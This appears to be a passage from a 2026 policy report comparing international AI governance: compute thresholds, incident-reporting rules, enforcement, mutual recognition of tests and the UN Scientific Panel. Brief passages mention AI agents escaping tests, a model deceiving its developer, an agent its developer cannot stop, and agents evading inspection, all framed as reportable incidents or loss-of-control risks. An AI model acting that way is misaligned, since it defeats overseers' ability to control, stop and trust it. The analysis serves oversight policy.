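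Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said at the UN Dialogue that the team had found some gaps but many more commonalities, and that social or cultural differences could explain most of the gaps. The work was still under way, and Iida gave no count of either. Japan launched the Hiroshima process, so it has an interest in finding that other frameworks fit with it.

The two documents are partly written for different readers. ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI makes recommendations only to policymakers at the regional level, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The Hiroshima code is for developers. If the code calls for companies to test their models and the guide calls for officials to promote testing, the two passages share a subject, but no company can satisfy one by doing the other. Grading them "equal" would be wrong even if the wording were almost identical. NIST's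 label "supports", which means that one action helps to achieve another, fits such pairs better.

### Which compute thresholds would catch an invented model

Compute thresholds should be among the easiest rules to compare, because they are numbers. Take an invented general-purpose model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developer trains it on about 16.7 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. For ordinary models, a common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

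6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

| Place | Test | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus risk criteria | No |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
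| China | No compute threshold in the filing rules; the test is whether a public service could sway opinion or mobilise people | Only if the developer offers such a service |

Training the model took five times the computation that triggers the European rule and half of what the South Korean and American state rules require. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The website Your AI Reference reports that the amendment did not change the core duties on general-purpose models.

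South Korea's threshold comes from the decree that implements its AI Basic Act (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that a draft of the detailed safety rules added risk-based criteria, so a model could pass the threshold and still not be subject to the duties. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the South Korean standard. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless called their safety duties for frontier AI a world first. By then, the EU's duties had already applied for five months, and they covered more models.

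A model can cross a threshold after its first training run. Suppose the developer improves it with another 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, raising the total from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶. California and South Korea both count later training as well as the original run, so the model would now be above both thresholds. A crosswalk that recorded only "10²⁶" would not show this, so it needs a separate row for what each government counts.

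Regulators and outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. The compliance blog Tech Jack Solutions, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports more than 30 models above the EU threshold in May 2026, up from about 12 in late April. Developers are unlikely to have trained 18 such models within weeks, so most of the rise probably reflects new estimates or a different way of counting. An estimation error would not change the result for the invented model, which is well away from both thresholds, but it could easily do so for a model near 10²⁶.

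On computation alone, the EU's category is a superset of California's, since every model above 10²⁶ operations is also above 10²⁵. The relationship between rules can change when their other conditions are included. The European rule covers only general-purpose models, while the South Korean threshold applies to AI systems. A huge model that could only predict the weather might fall under the South Korean rule but not the European one, so those two rules only intersect.

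Even if California and Europe used the same threshold, they would impose different duties. California requires developers of frontier models to publish reports about them, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Unlike Europe, it does not require developers to send a notification when a model passes the threshold.

### What counts as a reportable incident

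Incident rules are harder to compare, because each has a list of events, a deadline and a moment when the clock starts. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns that phrase into days. The main rules differ widely:

| Rulebook | Events | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
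| | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | Deaths | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Loss of control, or tampering with or theft of weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
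| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| South Korea (draft) | Serious safety incidents | 7 days |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Incidents above a set severity, for example a leak of more than a million people's data | 4 hours, or 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content | No fixed number of hours |

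The South Korean row is provisional because the safety notice was still a draft in August 2026. That month the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, asked the ministry to delay the notice until the government finished revising the AI Basic Act. The seven-day deadline comes from the earlier draft that Baker Botts described.

The lists of events matter more than the deadlines. The next table applies three sets of rules and the OECD's general definition of an AI incident to invented cases. The model in each case is large enough to fall under all three sets of rules.

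| Invented case | EU Code | California | China | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes a test and copies 5,000 customers' records | Yes, if the breach is serious | Probably not, unless it deceived its developer | Probably not, because the leak is small | Yes, if it violated people's rights |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Yes | No | Depends on the size of the loss | Probably a "hazard", which might lead to harm later |
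| A chatbot's bad medical advice leads to one death | Yes | No | Not under the cybersecurity rules | Yes |
| A chatbot produces a banned political slogan | No | No | Yes | No |
| An agent that its developer cannot stop blacks out a city, and hospital patients die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the blackout gets the same answer everywhere. For the two thefts, the answer in California depends on a short phrase. The state's law covers stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", so the theft of a company's most dangerous model might not be reportable there until someone used it to hurt people. In the EU, the same company would have five days to report the theft.

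The developer would still have to report the blackout by very different deadlines. If it discovered the blackout at 9 a.m. on 1 March, the Chinese authorities would expect a report by 1 p.m. that day, the European AI Office by 3 March, and New York by 4 March. California could wait until 16 March if the danger had passed, so for two weeks some officials would know more about the event than others. These reports go to domestic authorities, and the rules compared here do not require the developer to tell a foreign government.

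The United States and China could use such a table to define their incident channel. They could begin with events that both countries' rules already cover, such as the blackout, and add others one at a time. This would at first leave out the escaped agent, the case closest to the real break-in at Hugging Face, because neither California nor China would clearly require a report about it.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to standardise incident reports. It has 29 criteria, a few of them mandatory. They cover what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI system was involved. A company could send the same report to authorities in Brussels and Sacramento, and researchers could then count similar incidents across countries. The framework would make reports easier to compare, but it does not require anyone to report, set a deadline or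 establish which events should be reported.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. Under the July 2026 amendment, some providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The change applies to systems under the AI Office's exclusive authority. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A crosswalk based on the 2024 text would list a national regulator as the recipient of those reports. NIST's list still includes a January 2023 table comparing its framework with the *proposed* AI Act, which the EU has since rewritten, adopted and amended.

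### Databases of AI rules

Officials have to find the rules before they can make a crosswalk. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory collects national strategies, laws and programmes from around the world, and relies heavily on what governments submit. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets by Faveri and Marchant that cover narrower subjects in more depth. One covers more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations, and the other more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive, holds the texts of AI laws and policies, mostly from the United States, with summaries and subject tags.

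These collections generally treat a whole document as one entry. A search for "incident reporting" might find California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, but the results would not show that only one of them covers the theft of model weights when nobody is hurt. Schwab and colleagues came closer to a line-by-line comparison by extracting individual provisions, but only those on evaluation and verification. Extracting every duty from every AI law would take far more work, and someone would have to repeat part of it after each amendment.

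The collections also leave out much of what determines how a rule works. They cannot include secret texts, such as the detailed American testing framework, and they seldom record inspections, fines or informal pressure on companies. An official who relied on them would probably underestimate American control over frontier models, because the most important action of 2026 used export controls rather than an AI law. That action was the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

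### The Hiroshima reporting system

Another kind of collection, run by the OECD, records what companies do instead of what governments require. It opened on 7 February 2025 to check how organisations apply the Hiroshima code, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates*. Developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire on seven themes, including how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, for example, uses the system to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

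The questionnaire lets readers compare several companies' answers to the same question. A government writing an incident rule could look up which developers already have an incident procedure and who at each one is in charge of it.

Companies answer in their own words, and no outside inspector confirms the answers. Two developers could both report that they test for dangerous capabilities, even if one spends three months on it and the other an afternoon. The questionnaire has no passing score. Companies with weak practices can also decline to take part, so the published answers probably describe the more careful companies.

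Researchers could connect the two kinds of collection. If a crosswalk showed that a question in the Hiroshima system matched a duty in the EU's Code of Practice, a company could use the same answer for both, though the European regulator would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Equal text, unequal enforcement

Two laws with the same wording can have very different effects, because companies also consider what happens if they break them. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €18,000, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15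 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, more than 16,000 times the South Korean maximum.

Companies may follow a rule even when the fine is small, since many want to stay on good terms with the regulator. But a crosswalk that graded the two duties as equal would hide the difference between them. It could include extra columns for penalties, the date enforcement begins and the number of staff responsible. Those columns would also help with the EU's timetable, because the postponed duties on many high-risk systems are already in the Act but will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

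Matching text is also weak evidence of equal safety. Suppose two countries adopt the same sentence, "an independent body must test every frontier model before release", but one country's testers catch nine dangerous models out of ten and the other's catch three. Comparing the laws' wording would not reveal this difference, so finding out whether a rule works in practice takes other methods.

The finished crosswalks are also limited because the documents they compare mostly describe good practice without setting a minimum standard. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that AI Verify, by design, gives no pass or fail mark. A company could complete every matched item in a crosswalk, record a poor result for each, and still have followed both frameworks.

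### What mutual recognition needs beyond a crosswalk

A crosswalk can show that two countries require the same test, but a government that accepts a foreign result also has to trust the people who ran the test.

In one well-documented example, the EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that was meant to let each rely on the other's inspections of drug factories. Their rules were already similar, but that part of the agreement never came into operation. In 2014 the two sides began to evaluate how each other's inspectors worked. They agreed a new text in 2017, and the US regulator then recognised the member states' inspectorates in stages, finishing in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement was signed. Most of the work from 2014 onwards went into checking the inspectorates rather than comparing the rules.

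Under the agreement, each side accepts the other's findings about a factory but still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Governments could separate AI testing from release decisions in the same way. The United States might accept a British finding that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and still make its own decision about release.

An agreement on AI tests would need several things that a crosswalk does not provide. Both governments would have to agree on which tests it covers and what result counts as a failure. They would need a way to approve testing bodies, repeat visits to check that those bodies still met the required standards, and a right to suspend recognition if they did not. The receiving government would also need to see enough of the evidence to question it, which is difficult when the benchmark is classified or the developer treats the results as a trade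 secret.

Developers update AI models often, so a certificate for one version may mean little for the next, a problem that is much smaller for drug factories. A model can also behave differently with its safeguards removed. A certificate would have to identify the exact version, the safeguards in place and the tools the model could use, and both countries would have to agree which changes require a new test.

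Governments also need legal authority to accept foreign results. Article 39 of the AI Act allows bodies outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent standards. Article 39 does not cover the tests of frontier models under Article 55. California's law lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but it has no similar clause for foreign rules. At the UN Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed a minimum level of interoperability that starts with shared terms and compatible incident reports and leaves mutual recognition for later.

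The order makes sense because those earlier steps require much less trust. A government can read a foreign incident report and doubt it, ask questions or investigate for itself. But if it accepts a foreign safety certificate based on a poor test, a dangerous model can go on sale before anyone finds the problem.

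## What scientific panels can and cannot say about governance options

A crosswalk shows which rules are similar, but governments also need to know which rules work. They can ask scientists to review the evidence and write an account that many countries will accept as a starting point. Two international bodies now do this for AI: the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, and the UN Panel, which he co-chairs. Both have told governments much more about risks than about governance mechanisms, for which there is little evidence.

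### How scattered studies become an accepted text

Scientists who write an assessment review existing research instead of running new experiments. If 30 studies of a safeguard use different models and reach different results, the scientists have to decide which to trust, what the studies have in common and how confident to be. Governments are more likely to accept the answer if they helped choose the question and trust the people who answered it, so the procedure matters almost as much as the science.

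| Stage | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the governments at Bletchley; risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | From the UN General Assembly; opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Choice of authors | A chair and a writing team, with more than 100 experts contributing | 40 members, whom the Secretary-General proposed and the General Assembly appointed |
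| Review | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts | Members review each other's drafts and may consult outside experts informally |
| Approval | The writers have the final say | Each member signs off, and no single member has a veto |
| Update | Yearly, with shorter updates in between | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how the first edition of the International AI Safety Report worked. The British government alone set the procedure, and it gave the chair full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record a dissent. Ireland's representative recorded one, out of concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". The report's writers relied on published sources, so they could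 not use classified information or companies' confidential test results.

The UN chose its panel members more openly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and no country could have more than two members. The United States and China each have two. All members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 and expected a report by July. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, explained how the members managed this in *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (UN Transcripts, 2026). The members split into seven working groups, but everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. At the end, each member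 could approve or reject the whole text, and nobody rejected it, though the report would have recorded any rejection.

Ressa acknowledged that writers who need 40 people to agree "build toward the center", and told governments that they would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government can therefore treat the report's claims as widely accepted among the members, but it shouldn't assume that the Panel considered and rejected whatever is missing.

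### What the UN Panel found about mechanisms

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers governance as one of seven domains. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found them fragmented and concentrated at the level of companies, with little measurement of real-world effects. Some instruments include no way to measure anything, and others measure only inputs. For example, a government could count the inspectors it has hired without knowing whether they have found any dangerous models. The Panel warned that governance could become symbolic.

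It also listed the effectiveness of these instruments among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". An instrument can work very well even when the evidence about it is thin, so a company would be wrong to quote this as proof that regulation does not work.

Several of the Panel's other findings are more useful to someone designing a mechanism:

- **What to test.** Evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users. A rule that covers only the bare model could miss an agent that becomes dangerous once it has internet access.
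- **Several agents at once.** Tests of a single agent cannot detect risks that emerge when many agents interact.
- **Human oversight.** Nobody has turned this into a measurable requirement, so an inspector would struggle to check whether a company provides it.
- **Open models.** Developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. A licensing body that revoked permission at that point would achieve little.

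In September, the Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, about two months after the event and two days before the Security Council met. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief defines loss of control to mean that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". An obedient chatbot that helps a terrorist would fall outside this definition, although the Chinese glossary entry includes such cases. The definition binds no government, but the Panel includes both Chinese and American scientists, so its wording is a good starting point for the two countries' incident channel.

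The brief also reviews how other dangerous industries manage risk. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu cautioned that these measures may not be enough for AI agents as they become more capable and harder to monitor. An AI agent, unlike an aircraft, might try to evade inspection.

The Panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, which would be its closest look yet at mechanisms. It does not appear to have published the brief as of early December 2026.

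Its November brief covered the capacity countries need to benefit from AI. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network, reports that countries can build this capacity in more than one way and do not all need to develop frontier models. AI designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture has already brought documented benefits. The brief describes national training programmes, shared computing and local language resources, and leaves the choice to each government.

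According to the November brief, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A government that accepted a foreign certificate based on tests in English could therefore approve a model that is unsafe in the country's own language. The government could check for this using test questions written with native speakers, which would cost much less than repeating every foreign test.

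### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

The UN Panel has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can inform the choice between mechanisms but must leave the choice itself to governments. The difference often comes down to how a sentence is phrased, as these invented examples show:

| Invented statement | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|
| "In three trials, outside testers found more dangerous capabilities than the developers had." | Yes, as a finding |
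| "A government that wants incident reports within a day will need staff on call at night." | Yes, because it says what a choice would require |
| "Outside testing reduces risk more than self-reporting but delays releases by a month." | Yes, if the evidence supports both estimates |
| "Governments should require outside testing." | No, because it makes the choice for them |
| "Outside testers would find dangerous capabilities in military AI." | No, because military uses are excluded |

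Governments disagree about whether the Panel should recommend policies. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China made a similar request on its own behalf. India endorsed the bloc's statement but warned the Panel against becoming a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

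Britain and the EU raised the harder problem of what the Panel should do when its findings clearly call for action. Bengio said only that the members had kept this line in mind throughout their work. South Korea's request for the Panel's view on the value and limits of existing governance efforts fits the mandate better, because scientists can compare those efforts without telling anyone which to adopt.

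In its preliminary report, the Panel sometimes comes close to recommending policy. It calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent governance shift required". It also describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between governments, scientists and frontier developers. The second phrase is careful, and the Panel presents the platform as an addition to existing forums. But the United States opposes a UN role in governing AI, so its diplomats would hardly see the suggestion as neutral.

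The exclusion of military uses is firmer, but the same AI system can have both military and civilian uses. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel does consider cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists. It could therefore assess the danger of a criminal gang using a model to attack a power grid, but not the danger of an army doing the same. Autonomous weapons and the agreement between the United States and China on nuclear weapons are also outside its remit.

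The Panel's restriction to civilian AI leaves a serious gap in any study of verification. Suppose governments agreed to limit large training runs and asked the Panel whether inspectors could detect cheating. A state could try to avoid inspection by moving a run to a military laboratory. The Panel could analyse inspections of civilian data centres, but governments would need to get an analysis of military sites from someone else.

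### How the climate panel compares policies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked under a similar rule for decades. It has separate working groups on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (reducing emissions). The mitigation group constantly has to discuss policies, and it judges them against several criteria without adding up the scores.

In its 2022 report, the group considered how far policies cut emissions, what they cost, who bears the cost, what other benefits they bring and what institutions they need. It found that carbon prices had encouraged cheap emissions cuts but, at the prices then in force, had done less to encourage expensive ones. It also estimated how much various measures, such as solar power and protecting forests, could cut emissions by 2030 at different costs per tonne.

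A finance minister who reads that carbon prices encourage low-cost emissions cuts may want to introduce a carbon price, while a minister who mainly wants new industries may prefer subsidies. Both can use the same findings because the scientists did not decide for them whether low cost matters more than new industries.

An AI panel could compare incident reporting, outside testing and licensing by their effect on risk, their cost, the secrets they expose and the staff they require. At present it could not judge most of the effects on risk, because most rules for frontier AI are only a year or two old and safety has no standard unit of measurement. Climate researchers, by contrast, have had more than 30 years to study the results of Finland's 1990 carbon tax, and can measure them in tonnes of emissions. The AI panel could still assess much of the rest. For example, a government can work out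 how many inspectors a licensing scheme needs without knowing how many accidents it will prevent.

The IPCC's reports are also influential because governments approve them. Scientists write the long report, and representatives of 195 countries then approve its summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, this political support makes it easier to build the findings into national and international policies. A government that has approved a sentence will also find it awkward to dispute it in a later negotiation.

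Line-by-line approval is slow, however, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. The UN Panel's report cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. A comparison of testing methods could be obsolete before governments approve its summary.

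Requiring governments to approve a panel's summary can also weaken it. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the mitigation report's chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. The full chapter stayed in the report, but few ministers read a chapter that long. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the cuts were to the material comparing international agreements.

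Other UN bodies give governments a smaller role. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, lets them help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, but they scrutinize each line less closely. UNSCEAR, the scientific committee on radiation, lets governments comment on drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this lighter approach suits radiation because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. It suits AI less well, because the science is less stable and a panel would find it harder to avoid those topics.

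### The dispute over independence and legitimacy

The UN Panel is more separate from governments than any of these bodies, and some governments and researchers object to how it is set up, for different reasons. The United States thinks the UN should not be involved in this area, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel, and several academics want better proof that it is independent of governments and companies.

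The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members, and the appointments passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer quotes the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace, who called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Uruguay and others pushed back.

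The charge of dictating is weak, since the Panel cannot set or even recommend rules. The objection makes more sense as a worry that a shared scientific account could later strengthen the case for UN rules. The Panel has broad support, with votes from America's allies in Europe and Asia as well as from China and Russia. But the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, can easily ignore its findings.

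*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives the most detailed account of the negotiations over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented the 134 developing countries in those talks. These countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides on conflicts of interest, approval and the role of experts.

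Because the Panel works at a distance from governments, ministers cannot strike out awkward findings, but they also do not have to defend its report. Oweke argues that the Panel can still earn political legitimacy if it decides on its procedures openly and represents a range of perspectives.

Governments found it much easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of the technology industry. But four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Excluding them would remove people who know how companies build frontier models, though their employers have an interest in which mechanisms look effective.

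*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers cannot check whether the Panel is biased. It does not accuse anyone of bias, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. The Panel's report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It contains no declarations of the members' interests. It also relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, although the Panel warns in the same report that developers do too much of the safety testing themselves.

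Two weeks before the report came out, Ressa described the safeguards: members disclose their interests and keep those disclosures up to date, and access to meetings and documents is strictly limited. The UN also says the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", which answers the critics' question about whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC. The critics' other questions remain unanswered because the public still cannot see what the members disclosed.

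Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them, so confidential declarations are not unusual. A similar committee, with the power to exclude members from some discussions, would be a modest improvement and would not require the Panel to publish everything. The committee would matter most for the planned brief on governance instruments, where an expert might have to judge a rule that would cost their employer money.

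The critics also think the Panel smoothed over disagreements. The report states only that it represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa had said members could register an objection and that dissent "stays visible". But the final vote was on the whole text, so a member who disagreed with one paragraph could only accept it or reject all 45 pages. Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel set out competing views and say how strong the evidence is for each. A government considering licensing, for example, would learn more from "most members expect licensing to reduce accidents, but several expect developers to move abroad" than from "licensing has advantages and disadvantages".

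Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's report defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio regards this attempt at neutrality as itself political, because policies based on the report could overlook who is accountable. The criticism has some merit because lawmakers do copy definitions, as many have copied the OECD's. It is less convincing about the report as a whole, because the Panel also blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval.

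### A proposal to divide the work between two assessments

Pouget and colleagues foresaw many of these tensions in August 2024, before the UN had agreed to create its Panel. Their proposal came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous, independent and acceptable to every government, and recommended two separate assessments:

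| | UN assessment | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Wide range of AI risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI only |
| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together, as at the IPCC | Independent scientists |
| Frequency | A cycle of several years | At least once a year |
| Main strength | Political support | Speed and technical depth |

The independent assessment would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates. The OECD had the best record of producing technical reports every year, but many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The network of national AI safety institutes had close links with developers but few members, which did not include China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive and independent but had less secure funding. Pouget and colleagues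 also suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

The two assessments would be linked through joint events, shared advisers and perhaps a formal agreement that the UN would use the independent report. Each would keep its own timetable so that a diplomatic quarrel at the UN would not delay the technical work.

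Two assessments now exist, but not quite as the proposal intended. The International AI Safety Report has continued and still focuses on general-purpose AI. The UN chose a yearly report that scientists write and governments do not have to approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this design because they feared that a scientist-led UN process would dilute the material on advanced AI and still fail to gain the political support that comes from involving every government.

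It is too early to say whether they were right. The Panel quickly produced a brief on the Hugging Face break-in that dealt directly with advanced AI, which counts against the fear of dilution. The fear about political support looks better founded, given the American vote and the requests for recommendations that the Panel cannot make.

Bengio is involved in both bodies, and they also share evidence. Ressa described the International AI Safety Report as an important source for the UN Panel, which cites it repeatedly. This avoids wasted effort, but it also means that agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

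Neither assessment has an equivalent of the IPCC's mitigation group, which compares policies, and the 2024 proposal did not include one. But the proposal's division of labour could be adapted for comparing policies. Governments could choose the mechanisms and the criteria, and independent scientists could then estimate how each mechanism performs. This would give governments a stake in the comparison but no power to delete unwelcome results.

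## Which forums could produce a common vocabulary and a comparison of options

Scientists can estimate how well a mechanism works, but governments first have to agree on which mechanisms to compare and what to call them. No forum is well equipped for both jobs. The UN Dialogue has the widest attendance and a suitable mandate, but little money or staff. The OECD has the staff and the best record on definitions, but China is not a member. American and Chinese experts have written glossaries together, but no government has to use them.

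The table applies the same tests to each forum.

| Forum | Who attends | US and China | Expertise and staff | Mandate | Main products so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | 163 countries in 2026, plus companies and others | Both | Two UN agencies run the secretariat; the UN Panel supplies evidence | Discussion, then "common understandings" in 2027 | An 18-page summary |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Both have attended | The host's officials | Each host decides | Declarations, company pledges, the International AI Safety Report |
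| G7 and OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | US only | Permanent OECD staff and expert committees | Recommendations and reports | Definition of an AI system, Hiroshima code, incident reporting framework |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | No permanent staff; Britain offers its AI Security Institute | Political agreement by consensus | No text yet of the planned Manchester Compact |
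| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | China only | Unclear | Cooperation on AI development | A founding agreement |
| Official US-China talks | Two governments | Both | Officials of both governments | Whatever the two agree | A nuclear weapons agreement, an incident channel |
| Unofficial dialogues | Invited experts | Both, in some | Often high | None | Parallel glossaries, scientists' statements |

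### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

The first session of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 of the 193 UN members were absent, although Brookings describes the session as the first AI forum where all 193 sat at the same table. More than 60 ministers attended, as did over 1,000 organisations from industry, research and civil society, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

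Many of these countries were new to the subject. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of countries outside existing international AI initiatives at 118. Even if all 75 other UN members came to Geneva, more than 80 of the 118 must have come too.

The United States took part at a low level. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that it had spoken against the project in the Security Council the day before the launch in September 2025. In Geneva, an adviser from the White House science office gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth.

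The format left little time to compare rules. According to the United Nations transcript, the panel on making national approaches work together had five speakers and 25 minutes, with three minutes for each answer. That was enough time for Syed Ahmed of Infosys to explain why his company's automated matching had failed, but not for a government to find out what another government's testing rule requires.

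The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so these need investment and cooperation.
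3. Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on approaches that fit together.

Two governments could accept all four and still disagree about whether anyone should test a frontier model before release. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, acknowledged this at the close of the session, saying that the world had ambition and principles but faced "a gap of practical mechanisms", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

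Even the third area is weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, examined the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan and the G77 and China (a bloc that includes Uruguay) did not mention human rights. The article found the most agreement on access to AI technology, and very little on which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

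The co-chairs recorded the main disagreement, writing that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) highlights this line. "Institutional forms" includes the question of who should make the rules, which divided the Security Council two weeks later.

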